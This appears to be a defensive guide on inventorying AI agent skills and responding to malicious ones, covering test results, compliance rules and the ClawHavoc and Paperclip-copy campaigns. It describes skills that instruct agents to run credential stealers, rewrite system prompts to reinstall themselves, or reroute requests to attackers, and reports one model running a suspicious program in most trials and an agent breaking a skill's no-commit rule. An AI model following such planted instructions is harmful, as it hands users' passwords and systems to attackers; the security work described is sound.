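A skill that passes every test alone can still fail once the agent has other skills to choose from. Yan and colleagues tested 312 pairs of skills that do the same job. Adding the similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an unrelated skill. The agents completed just as many tasks, so a test that checks only completion would have missed the drop in use.

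In one of these pairs, a project's `checkpoint` skill instructed the agent to save a handover note and not to commit any work to Git. With the similar skill installed, the agent completed the task but broke this rule by committing the work. A firm should therefore test for the specific behavior it installed a skill to get.

Agents also perform worse with larger collections. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills and found that performance dropped most between 1 and 10, mostly because models used no skill at all. By contrast, the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose the right skill 96 to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills and 64% of the time with 256. According to the survey, where performance declines depends on factors such as how long and how distinct the skill descriptions are.

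Task success also depends on how the agent receives its skills. In *EconSkills* (2026), agents that looked up economic data on live websites succeeded in 28.1% of tasks without skills, 11.4% when they received all 50 skills at once, and 28.3% when they received five skills selected for each task.

Combining skills can also create security risks. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,520 ClawHub skills for ten dangerous combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Individually, 651 of the skills had none of these combinations. A program flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills because the two skills together had at least one dangerous combination.

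Most of these flags were false alarms. A person checked a sample of 200 with help from two language models, and judged that about 18.2% of the flagged combinations were real risks. From this, the researchers estimate that around 4% of all the pairs are risky, though this also depends on an assumption about how the risks overlap.

An agent with a risky pair of skills installed will not necessarily misuse it. When asked directly to download and run a suspicious program, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 36 of 39 trials and only downloaded it in the other three. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, models complied most often when no skills were installed, which suggests that the model's tendency to comply mattered more than the particular pair.

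*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found larger effects in sandbox tests designed to link skills together. Attacks that almost never worked with single skills succeeded more than 33% of the time with combined ones. This shows that approving skills one at a time can miss risks that arise when they are combined. The test cases were constructed, so the rate doesn't measure how often ordinary collections cause harm.

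### Storing a fingerprint of the skill set

A request to Anthropic's API can include up to 20 skills. Twenty skills form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets, counting the empty one. Each run in Yan and colleagues' study took about five minutes. At that speed, five test requests for every pair would take 79 hours on one machine, and five for every set would take about 50 years.

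The firm therefore has to choose which sets to test, and the inventory lists the sets installed on its machines. If 200 laptops have 140 different sets, testing one set directly covers few laptops. Anthropic suggests grouping skills by role, such as sales or engineering. With five such groups and no personal additions, the firm would have only five sets to test. It could then add tests for pairs of skills that have similar descriptions or a dangerous combination of capabilities. Wang and colleagues' program checks an installed set for such combinations in under a millisecond.

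Each test result should include a fingerprint of the set. The firm lists every enabled skill with its scope, name and folder hash, sorts the list, and hashes it:

S = H( personal, `deploy-site`, F₁; project, `weekly-report`, F₂; … )

Sorting the list discards the order in which the agent saw the skills. This seems acceptable, because reversing the order changed the use of the original skill by only 0.6 points in Yan and colleagues' tests. The scope has to stay in the list, because they found that where a skill is installed largely determines which of two similar skills runs.

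S covers only the skills, so the result also needs the rest of the configuration:

```yaml
skill set: SHA-256, begins 0d94be71
list of skills: stored with this result
model: exact identifier
agent: Claude Code, exact version
settings and permissions: SHA-256, begins 77ac1e05
tool definitions: SHA-256, begins c3f8d260
tests: deployment tests, version 3
result: 46 of 50 runs passed on 5 October 2026
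```

If one of these values changes, the old result still describes the old configuration but may not apply to the new one. The type of change indicates which tests to repeat, and repeating all of them after every change would be wasteful.

| Change | What to repeat |
| - | - |
| A skill's files | Its security review, its own tests and the tests of sets that include it |
| Only a skill's description | A review of the new text, and tests of which skill the agent chooses |
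| A skill added to or removed from the set | The check for dangerous combinations, and tests of which skill the agent chooses |
| The model | All behavioral tests, but not the reading of the code |
| The agent's version | Tests of which skills load and which one the agent chooses |
| A linked page or tool definition | A review of the new text, and tests of the skills that use it |
| Wider permissions | Safety tests, and the decision about where the skill may run |

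Anthropic also recommends repeating evaluations periodically. Repeated evaluations can reveal changes the record doesn't cover, such as a remote tool that returns different results even though its definition hasn't changed.

### What OWASP asks for

An auditor needs evidence of what the firm approved and tested, and the records above can provide it. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* lists missing records and controls as a risk in its own right, under the heading "No Governance", and rates its severity as medium. OWASP recommends that firms:

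- keep a central inventory with each skill's name, version, hash, installation date, installer and latest scan status
- require approval for every installation
- log file access, network calls, shell commands and changes to the agent's memory
- give agents their own identities, with limited credentials that the firm replaces regularly
- connect skill records to existing systems for managing software and IT requests
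- revoke skills when an employee leaves or a security incident occurs

The recommendation about departing employees covers a case that scans alone would miss. If a developer leaves the invented firm but a shared server still runs a skill with that developer's credentials, the scanner will report the skill as unchanged and approved. The firm can find the skill if it has recorded who installed it.

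OWASP's field list omits the skill's source and the agents that can load it, so the list is a minimum. Some of the supporting evidence is also weak. For example, it includes an incident in which an agent deleted large amounts of a Meta researcher's email, which a list of skills would not have prevented.

The document is voluntary guidance. It is version 0.5, from June 2026, and OWASP classes it as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work. The project's OWASP repository lists the same work as version 1.0 but still preparing for launch. An audit report should therefore cite the exact document and date.

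### What general rules require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of controls for US federal systems that many other organisations also use. Its control CM-8 covers inventories. myctrl.tools' *CM-8 System Component Inventory* reproduces the control's wording and places it in the low, moderate and high security baselines. The Art of Service's *CM-8(1) System Component Inventory* reproduces an addition to CM-8 about updates. Open Security Architecture's *SI-07 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* describes control SI-7, which covers unauthorised changes and belongs to the moderate and high baselines.

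None of these controls mentions skills, so the last column of this table is inference.

| Rule | What it requires | What a firm could infer for skills |
| - | - | - |
| CM-8 | An accurate, complete inventory of system components without duplicates, in the detail the organisation considers necessary | List each skill, and count a linked folder once |
| CM-8(1) | Updates to the inventory with every installation, removal and system update | Record a skill when someone installs it, not at the next audit |
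| SI-7 | Tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information the organisation selects, and a response it chooses | Compare folder hashes and block mismatches |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems that can automatically log events throughout their lifetime | Log which version of a skill was active |

The NIST controls leave much to the organisation, so a firm could decide that listing Claude Code as one component, without its skills, is detailed enough. That would be hard to defend for skills that contain scripts, because scripts are software by any ordinary definition. CM-8 is less clear about skills that contain only written instructions, though SI-7 can cover information as well as software. NIST's discussion of SI-7, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-7*, lists cryptographic hashes as one way to check integrity.

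The EU AI Act's logging duty applies only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as some that screen job applicants. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually wouldn't be covered. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require a skill inventory, but if a log entry gives only a skill's name, it would be hard to find out later what the system was told to do.

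Rules written for agents may follow. OWASP reports that in January 2026 NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on AI agent security, and took comments until 9 March. The request placed no duties on firms.

### The case against a heavy inventory

If the invented firm has 300 skill versions and each review takes 30 minutes, one round of reviews takes 150 hours. Testing is also expensive. Yan and colleagues put the cost of their study at about $5,550 for one platform. A firm can save time and money by reusing each approval on every machine where the skill has the same hash, and by reserving the longest reviews for skills that run code or use the network. It can also delete skills that nobody uses, which takes less work than reviewing them.

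Slow approval can make the inventory less complete. A developer who has to wait two weeks for a skill may paste its text into an ordinary project file, which skill scanners don't check. The firm can avoid some of this by letting developers try unreviewed skills immediately in a sandbox that contains no passwords or customer data.

An inventory can also become a record of employees' work. OWASP calls for recording the installer's identity, and usage logs can show who worked on what and at what hour. To find a harmful skill, the firm usually needs to know only which machine it is on. The firm can keep the link between machines and people in a separate system, delete detailed usage logs after a fixed period, and forbid managers to use these records for performance reviews. Some countries require employers to consult staff representatives before introducing such monitoring. Deleting usage logs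 sooner can hinder investigators, who may need them months later.

The most serious objection is that a firm can complete all this paperwork without stopping any harmful skills. If no program checks the approvals before a skill loads, a rejected skill can still run. An unenforced list still helps the firm find copies of a harmful skill after an incident, but that may not justify hours of review for every skill. A small firm would probably do better to start with an automatic scan and a hash check on its riskiest machines, and add fields only when someone needs them for a decision.

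### Measuring the quality of an inventory

Four numbers give a manager or auditor most of the information they need. The figures here are again invented and describe an inventory with 2,400 installations of 300 different skills.

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
| - | - | - |
| Coverage | Pick machines at random, search them by hand, and count how many of the installed skills are in the inventory | 110 of 125, or 88% |
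| Freshness | Share of installations that a scan has confirmed in the past 24 hours | 2,040 of 2,400, or 85% |
| Ownership | Share of skills with a named owner who still works at the firm | 270 of 300, or 90% |
| Verification | Share of installations whose current hash matches an unexpired approval | 1,680 of 2,400, or 70% |

The right maximum age for a record depends on how quickly the records change. CM-8 lets each organisation set its own review interval, and Tarleton State University's *CM-8* requires a review once a year. Yearly reviews may be enough for servers and printers, but not for skills, which can update themselves overnight.

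A verification rate is misleading unless it is reported with the inventory's coverage. If the inventory includes 88% of installed skills and the firm has verified 70% of those, it has verified only about 62% of all installed skills (0.88 × 0.70 ≈ 0.62).

Multiplying coverage by verification also shows when someone has raised the verification rate without improving security. If someone deletes 400 unverified entries from the inventory but leaves the skills on the laptops, verification rises from 70% to 84%, because 1,680 of the remaining 2,000 entries have a match. Coverage falls from 88% to about 73%, so the product stays at 62%.

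Averages can also hide the installations that matter most. The firm is worse off if the unverified 30% includes every skill on the website's servers than if it consists of writing guides on laptops. The firm should therefore report the numbers separately for skills that can run code on systems with customer data or access to the live website. Someone other than the inventory's keeper should pick the machines for the coverage check, so that the keeper cannot tidy them beforehand.

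## Using the inventory when a skill turns out to be malicious

When a skill turns out to be malicious, a firm has to find every machine that had it, work out where it ran and undo the damage. Two campaigns from 2026 show what the inventory needs to contain to support this work.

### ClawHavoc and its different counts

At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The attackers disguised their skills as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders and other popular software.

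Most of these skills had a "Prerequisites" section in their instructions that told the user to install a helper program first. The malware came from this step rather than from the skill itself. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs cannot scan, and Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal. The command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which people use to log in to servers.

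Other counts of the campaign differ because they cover different dates and measure different things. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, more than double the earlier number, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to 8%. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), from the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, counts 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February. Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository, so its figure includes packages that ClawHub had already removed, and it may count several versions of one skill separately. Li and colleagues also describe 1,184 skills as compromised, but the attackers uploaded new skills under 12 accounts rather than taking over existing ones.

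OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* counts 28 skills uploaded between 27 and 29 January and 386 between 31 January and 2 February. *ClawdPwned*, a research audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, found only 49 likely to be malicious.

No published list of malicious skills is final. A firm that searched its inventory for the 341 skills Koi first listed and then stopped would have missed the 483 that Koi added over the next two weeks. ClawHub later began scanning skills, but between February and May Unit 42 found five malicious ones that ClawHub had not blocked.

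### Skills that were harmless at first

In a July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, an attacker published harmless skills and changed them later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the main events from public records. The attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills, and published the copy under a similar name.

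| Date | Event |
| - | - |
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's repository |
| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still unchanged |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code to the repository, outside the skill documents |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide to the skills |
| 30 July | The attacker adds code that runs when someone installs the copied program |
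| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories, within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The guide, `setup-installation.md`, instructed agents to download and run a program that searched for passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker. Agents were supposed to open the guide only when someone wanted to install or start Paperclip, so the main skill files described ordinary tasks. The attacker also published two malicious Python packages that month, and other researchers spotted both within two hours, but the skills stayed up for three weeks and appeared in the registry's list of trending skills.

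By the time of the removal, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. That total combines the counters of several related skills, so someone who installed the whole family would have been counted once for each skill. It also includes installs from before 11 July, while the skills were still harmless. Zenity does not know how many people the attack affected.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that removing the skills from the registry did not remove installed copies, which users had to delete by hand. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub automatically hides a skill after more than three users report it. This stops new users from finding the skill but also leaves installed copies in place.

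### The response in order

A firm that learns of a malicious skill can work through nine steps:

1. Save a copy of the inventory, the logs and the skill's files.
2. Search the inventory for the skill's hashes, source and name.
3. Find which machines had the bad version, and when.
4. Find which agents ran it.
5. Isolate those machines.
6. Replace the credentials that the skill could have read.
7. Delete every copy and block new ones.
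8. Look for changes outside the skill folder.
9. Verify that the skill is gone.

If a machine is visibly sending data to an attacker, the firm should disconnect it at once and do the rest afterwards.

Saving the files comes first because deletion and updates destroy evidence. The firm may not be able to download the skill again. In the Zenity case, for example, GitHub removed the attacker's repositories. Evidence on the machine can also disappear quickly, and one malicious program in that campaign deleted its downloaded part after 60 seconds.

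The firm may need the files for the search as well, because security companies publish different kinds of hashes. Koi published hashes of the malware that victims downloaded, not of the skill folders. Antiy published hashes of individual skill files, but it used MD5, an older method, so a firm that stored only SHA-256 hashes cannot compare them with its own. If the firm has the files, it can compute whatever hash a report uses. It should keep the saved copy where no agent reads it, such as in an encrypted archive on the security team's own storage.

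### Choosing what to search for

Each search key finds copies that the others can miss.

| Search key | What it finds | What it can miss or get wrong |
| - | - | - |
| Folder hash | Exact copies of a bad version | Copies with any difference, such as lines that an installer added |
| Hash of one malicious file | That file in any skill | Edited versions of the file |
| Source repository | Every skill and version from it | Copies whose source nobody recorded |
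| Publisher | Other skills from the same account | Skills that the attacker published under another account |
| Name | Edited copies and copies without a source | Renamed copies, and it also finds unrelated skills |
| Attacker's server, in network logs | Machines that contacted it, whatever the skill's name | Attacks that use another server |

In the Zenity case, the attacker put byte-identical copies of the setup guide in seven places on 11 July. One search of an inventory with a hash for every file could have found all seven, while a search of `SKILL.md` hashes alone could not have found the guide. But Zenity lists three variants of the guide, each with its own hash, so the firm has to search for all three. Zenity also publishes hashes of the skills' archives, which will not match a folder hash in the inventory.

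Searching the inventory by name is a useful first step, but names are a poor basis for deciding whether an installed skill is malicious. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill called `clawhub` that disappeared from the registry on 3 February, while a variant called `clawdhub1` stayed available and had nearly 100 installations. Koi's list includes many names with random endings, such as `auto-updater-161ks`, but also `update`, which could easily be the name of a harmless skill. In the Zenity case, the attacker kept the names of the genuine Paperclip skills, so the malicious versions could be distinguished only by their source or content.

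The firm can link skills that have nothing else in common if they use the same attacker's server. OpenSourceMalware reports that all the skills it found used one server. Searching the skill files for that server's address would often have failed, because many of the skills linked Mac users to another site, where a script contained the address in encoded form. The firm's network logs would have shown the connection to the server. For the campaign Zenity reported, the firm should search those logs for the attacker's domain name. Zenity advises using the IP addresses only in combination with the domain name and the time.

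### What the search for 157 malicious skills found about publishers

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful count of malicious skills so far, and it also shows how much a search by publisher can find. The study collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two public catalogues that index skills on GitHub. This is the scan that Bhardwaj cites.

The researchers narrowed the collection down in three stages. A program, helped by a language model, searched the scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns and flagged 4,287 skills. The researchers then ran each of these in a closed container with fake passwords and keys, for up to 60 seconds at a time, and recorded its network connections and file access. Of these skills, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake passwords to an outside address. Two of the researchers independently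 reviewed these and counted a skill as malicious only if both considered this at least probable. That left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the collection. The catalogues removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The true number of malicious skills is probably higher. Two researchers checked 413 of the flagged skills that the sandbox test had not confirmed, and 1.9% of them were attacks that the test had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 unconfirmed skills would include about 78 missed attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that waits for a trigger, and it is unclear how much of that code is harmful. The researchers also did not run the 94,093 skills without suspicious patterns.

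One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Those 85 skills imitated 85 brands and shared 26 identical lines of text, including an assurance that the user's credentials would never leave the machine. ClawHavoc was similarly concentrated. Antiy counted 1,184 packages, of which one account had uploaded 677 (57%) and the top two accounts together 1,067 (90%).

Once one skill from a publisher turns out to be malicious, the firm should look up everything else it has from that publisher. This takes one query if the inventory records the account or repository owner and not just the author label in the header. Other skills from the account are suspect but not proven malicious, since someone may have stolen an honest publisher's account.

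A search by publisher alone would have missed 72 of the 157 skills, even if the firm had known about the largest publisher. Liu and colleagues also found a family of skills that came from three publishers but used the same software packages and infrastructure. A search for those packages, or for a distinctive line of text such as one of the 26, can connect accounts that look unrelated.

Some malicious skills are also almost identical to legitimate ones. The researchers describe a copy of a presentation-making skill to which an attacker had added three lines, on top of the original 484. The added lines had the agent run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. Someone comparing the two versions by eye could easily miss the added lines, but the versions have different hashes.

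### Why a current list is not enough

A machine that had the malicious version of a skill last month can look unaffected in a list of what is installed today. The firm needs to know what each machine had installed on a given past date, and it can work this out if the inventory keeps dated entries.

Suppose the invented firm uses a skill from a public registry called `release-notes`. Its author's account publishes a malicious version, B, at 12:00 on 3 September. The firm learns of this on 24 September and blocks the attacker's server at 12:00 that day. A daily scan of laptop-117 gave these results, with B in every scan from 6 to 19 September:

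| Scan | Version found |
| - | - |
| 5 September, 09:00 | A, harmless |
| 6 September, 09:00 | B, malicious |
| 19 September, 09:00 | B, malicious |
| 20 September, 09:00 | C, repaired |

The laptop had B for at least 13 days, from 6 to 19 September. It could have had B for almost 15 days, if B arrived just after the scan on 5 September and stayed until just before the one on 20 September. A list made today would show only C.

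In general, let *a* be the last scan before B appeared and *b* the first scan after it disappeared. If the harmful period lasted from *p* to *q*, the firm should treat the machine as possibly affected when

*a* < *q* and *b* > *p*

The firm should use the wider interval, from *a* to *b*, when it looks for suspicious activity, because the attack may have happened soon after the update.

A scan can also miss the bad version. If a laptop had A on 2 September and C on 21 September, with no scan in between, it may have had B for up to 18 days. An installer's log or the history of a lockfile may show whether it did. If neither does, the firm has to assume that the laptop had B. Daily scans shorten the gap but can still miss B, since someone could install it at 10:00 and replace it at 16:00.

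To keep this history, the scanner must never overwrite the record of an earlier version. When it finds a new hash, it records an end time for the old entry and adds a new one. When a skill disappears, it records only the end time. The server should also record when it received each report, since a laptop's clock can be wrong, and keep the entries in an append-only log.

The firm needs separate evidence of when the skill was harmful. In the Zenity campaign, someone who installed a skill on 8 July and never updated it had the harmless text. The firm should still delete that copy, because its next update would come from the attacker. When an attack works through a linked page, as in AIR's demonstration, the firm has to find out when the page changed.

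### From 200 machines to nine

The invented firm searches its 200 machines for `release-notes` and finds it on 60. The dated entries show that 22 of these had version B during the harmful period, and 14 still have it. The usage logs show that agents on nine of the 22 ran the skill during that period.

| Question | Machines | What to assume if the record is missing |
| - | - | - |
| Which machines hold the skill? | 60 of 200 | Any of the 200 could hold it, so someone has to search them all |
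| Which had the bad version during the harmful period? | 22 of 60 | All 60 had it |
| Which ran it, according to the logs? | 9 of 22 | All 22 ran it |

If the inventory has names but no versions, the firm has to assume that all 60 machines had B. If it has current versions but no dates, the firm can identify the 14 machines that still have B but will miss the eight that have since moved to another version, including laptop-117. Without dates, the firm also can't rule out that some of the other 140 machines had the skill and deleted it.

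These gaps increase the number of passwords and keys the firm has to replace. If the skill could have read 12 on each machine, the firm has to replace 22 × 12 = 264. If the inventory had recorded only skill names, the firm would have to replace 60 × 12 = 720.

The count of 22 affected machines also depends on how complete the inventory is. If the inventory covers 88% of installed skills, the actual number is closer to 22 ÷ 0.88 = 25, so the search missed about three, which network logs may reveal.

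Zenity's advice for the nine machines depends on whether the malicious program ran. If it did, the firm should treat both the agent and the machine as compromised. If someone only installed or used the skill, the firm should investigate it as an exposure. An agent could have used a Paperclip skill to plan a project without opening the setup guide. But according to Koi, an ordinary market search with ClawHub's `better-polymarket` was enough to give the attacker control of the machine. Unless the firm has good evidence that the harmful part did not run, it should treat all nine machines as compromised.

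The remaining 13 machines have no record of use. Suppose the firm checks its logging and finds that it worked throughout on eight of them and had gaps on the other five. The firm should treat those five like the nine, because Zenity recommends replacing credentials when a firm can't rule out that the malicious program ran. For the eight, someone should check network logs and traces on the disk before deciding whether to replace credentials.

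### Which products log the use of skills

Anthropic's products can record skill use, but in most cases the customer has to set this up before an incident.

| Product | What it can record | What the customer has to do |
| - | - | - |
| Claude Cowork | The skills and plugins in each session | Set a destination for the events, and switch on tool details to get the names of outside skills |
| Claude Code | How often agents activated each skill | Switch on telemetry, and tool details for the names |
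| Compliance API for Claude Enterprise | The text of Cowork and Claude Code sessions, including skill content, in beta | Switch on the API |
| Claude Platform, for a firm's own applications | Changes to skills, but not their use | Log the skills in every request |

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes how Cowork exports activity records using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending such records to a monitoring system. By default, a skill that does not come from Anthropic appears under a placeholder name, so the log shows that someone used an outside skill but not which one. An administrator can change this for sessions that start in the desktop program, but those that start on the web or in the mobile app always keep the placeholder.

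Anthropic's *Monitoring* for Claude Code also tells customers to enable telemetry themselves. DX's *claude_code_skill_breakdowns*, which documents an analytics product that imports these records, warns that skills written by users or third parties appear as "custom_skill" unless another setting is on. If the invented firm had left that setting off, it could not tell `release-notes` from any other outside skill in its log. DX's records contain the skill's name and the number of activations but no hash, so the firm has to match each use with the inventory's dated entry for that machine to find out which version ran.

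The Compliance API gives a firm's security tools access to activity records. For the Claude Platform, those records include skill changes but not prompts or responses, according to Anthropic.

Other products need the same check before a firm relies on their logs. In VS Code, for example, agent sessions and the local Copilot chat send telemetry through separate systems, and skills.sh's *otel* warns that a setting for one may not apply to the other.

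### Why a missing record is not proof

A machine with no record of using the skill may still have run it, because logging may have started later or the record may have expired. According to Anthropic, its Compliance API records only activity that occurs after the customer first enables it, and an export of Claude's audit logs covers only the past 180 days. A firm that learns of an attack seven months later therefore can't get the earliest entries from an export.

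The log may also have failed without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Monitoring* for Cowork explains that a session loads its settings when it starts, so switching on logging does not affect sessions already open. Cowork also silently drops records if the firm restricts network access and has not put its log server on the list of permitted sites.

A log that records only activations also misses agents that open a skill's files directly. In ClawHavoc, the user was supposed to download the program or paste the command by hand, and could have done so after reading the skill's page, without involving an agent. An attacker on the machine can also delete local logs. Liu and colleagues describe a pair of malicious skills, one that removed traces and another that hid ongoing activity.

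A firm can learn more from a missing record if it tests its logging. It could install a harmless skill called `log-check` on every machine, run it daily and confirm that the log server receives the record. The test should start the skill both by typing its name and by letting the model choose it, because the two methods can produce different records. If the server received laptop-118's test record every day in September but no record of `release-notes`, that is fair evidence that no agent activated `release-notes` there that month. This evidence does not rule out direct file reads or commands that a person pasted.

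### Isolating machines and replacing credentials

Isolating a machine means cutting it off from the network, except for the security team's access, and ending its agent sessions, which would otherwise keep the skill's instructions. If the firm has uploaded the skill to a hosted workspace, it must also disable the skill there and block the agents' access keys.

The firm should isolate a machine before replacing its credentials, or the malware may steal the new ones too. It should create the new credentials on a clean machine and revoke the old ones, which the thief could otherwise keep using.

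To decide which credentials to replace, the firm can start with those the skill looked for. On macOS and Linux, the program in the Zenity campaign checked 71 locations in the user's home folder and 56 in the current project. Its targets included SSH keys, credentials for cloud accounts, package registries and databases, and `.env` files, in which developers often keep passwords. Antiy advises OpenClaw users who had a malicious skill to replace the credentials of all accounts connected to the agent. This broader rule is safer if nobody knows what the skill read.

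The firm also has to find out whether anyone used the stolen credentials. For laptop-117, it should check the logs of its cloud accounts and code repositories from 5 September onwards. Keys for publishing software deserve special attention, because a thief could use them to put malicious code into the firm's own packages or skills.

### Removing copies and looking outside the folder

The inventory's paths and links show where the copies are. The firm has to delete the real folders and remove the skill from code repositories, including other branches, and from the images it uses to set up new laptops. A lockfile that still lists the skill could lead an installer to restore it. Zenity warns that other repositories and catalogues may also have copied the instructions. The firm should therefore block the malicious hashes and the source, so that its approval check stops a later installation.

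A malicious skill may have changed other parts of the agent before anyone deleted it. The Next Web reports that one skill Zenity found directed the agent to rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it follows in every session, so that the agent would reinstall the skill after deletion. Another replaced Claude's built-in skill for creating skills with an imitation.

Liu and colleagues found skills that targeted the agent's configuration. One sent all requests for Claude models through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read every prompt and document. Another used hooks to monitor each of the agent's actions and send the results away. A third came with a settings file that connected the agent to an MCP server in the attacker's workspace.

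Memory files are harder to judge because a malicious instruction may be split into fragments that each look harmless. In an article in The Hacker News, researchers at Palo Alto Networks warn that an attacker can store such fragments in an agent's long-term memory, where the agent later combines them.

The firm should compare these places with copies from before the machine first had the bad version:

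- system prompts, identity files and project instructions
- long-term memory
- permission settings and the address of the model
- hooks and MCP server settings
- other skills, including the ones that came with the agent

For laptop-117, the copies have to be from 09:00 on 5 September or earlier. If the firm has none that old, it can reset the agent to its original settings and accept that the agent will lose its memory.

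Malware can also leave its own traces. The programs in the Zenity campaign created small marker files, such as `~/.paperclip_ai`, to avoid running twice. Zenity recommends combining these with other evidence, such as a known hash or a connection to the attacker's server. If an attacker had full control of a machine, as with `better-polymarket`, erasing the machine and setting it up again is safer than repairing it, because nobody can list everything the attacker might have changed.

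### Verifying the removal

The deletion command can report success but leave copies of the skill behind if it covered only some of the folders. The firm should scan again and also check by a different method, such as a full-disk search for the malicious file's hash and for a distinctive line of its text. The search should include some of the 140 machines where the inventory did not list the skill.

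The firm then restarts the agents and scans again the next day and a few weeks later, since an instruction left in memory could cause an agent to reinstall the skill. It should also confirm that the old credentials no longer work, that a test machine blocks installation of the malicious version, and that no machine still tries to contact the attacker's server. The firm records the time of each removal in the inventory and keeps the earlier entries, because a later report may show that the attack began earlier than first thought.

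In the invented firm, 57 of the 60 machines pass these checks on the first day. The other three are laptops that have not connected since the search began. Their last reports are too old to show whether they still have the skill, so the firm locks their accounts until it has scanned the laptops.
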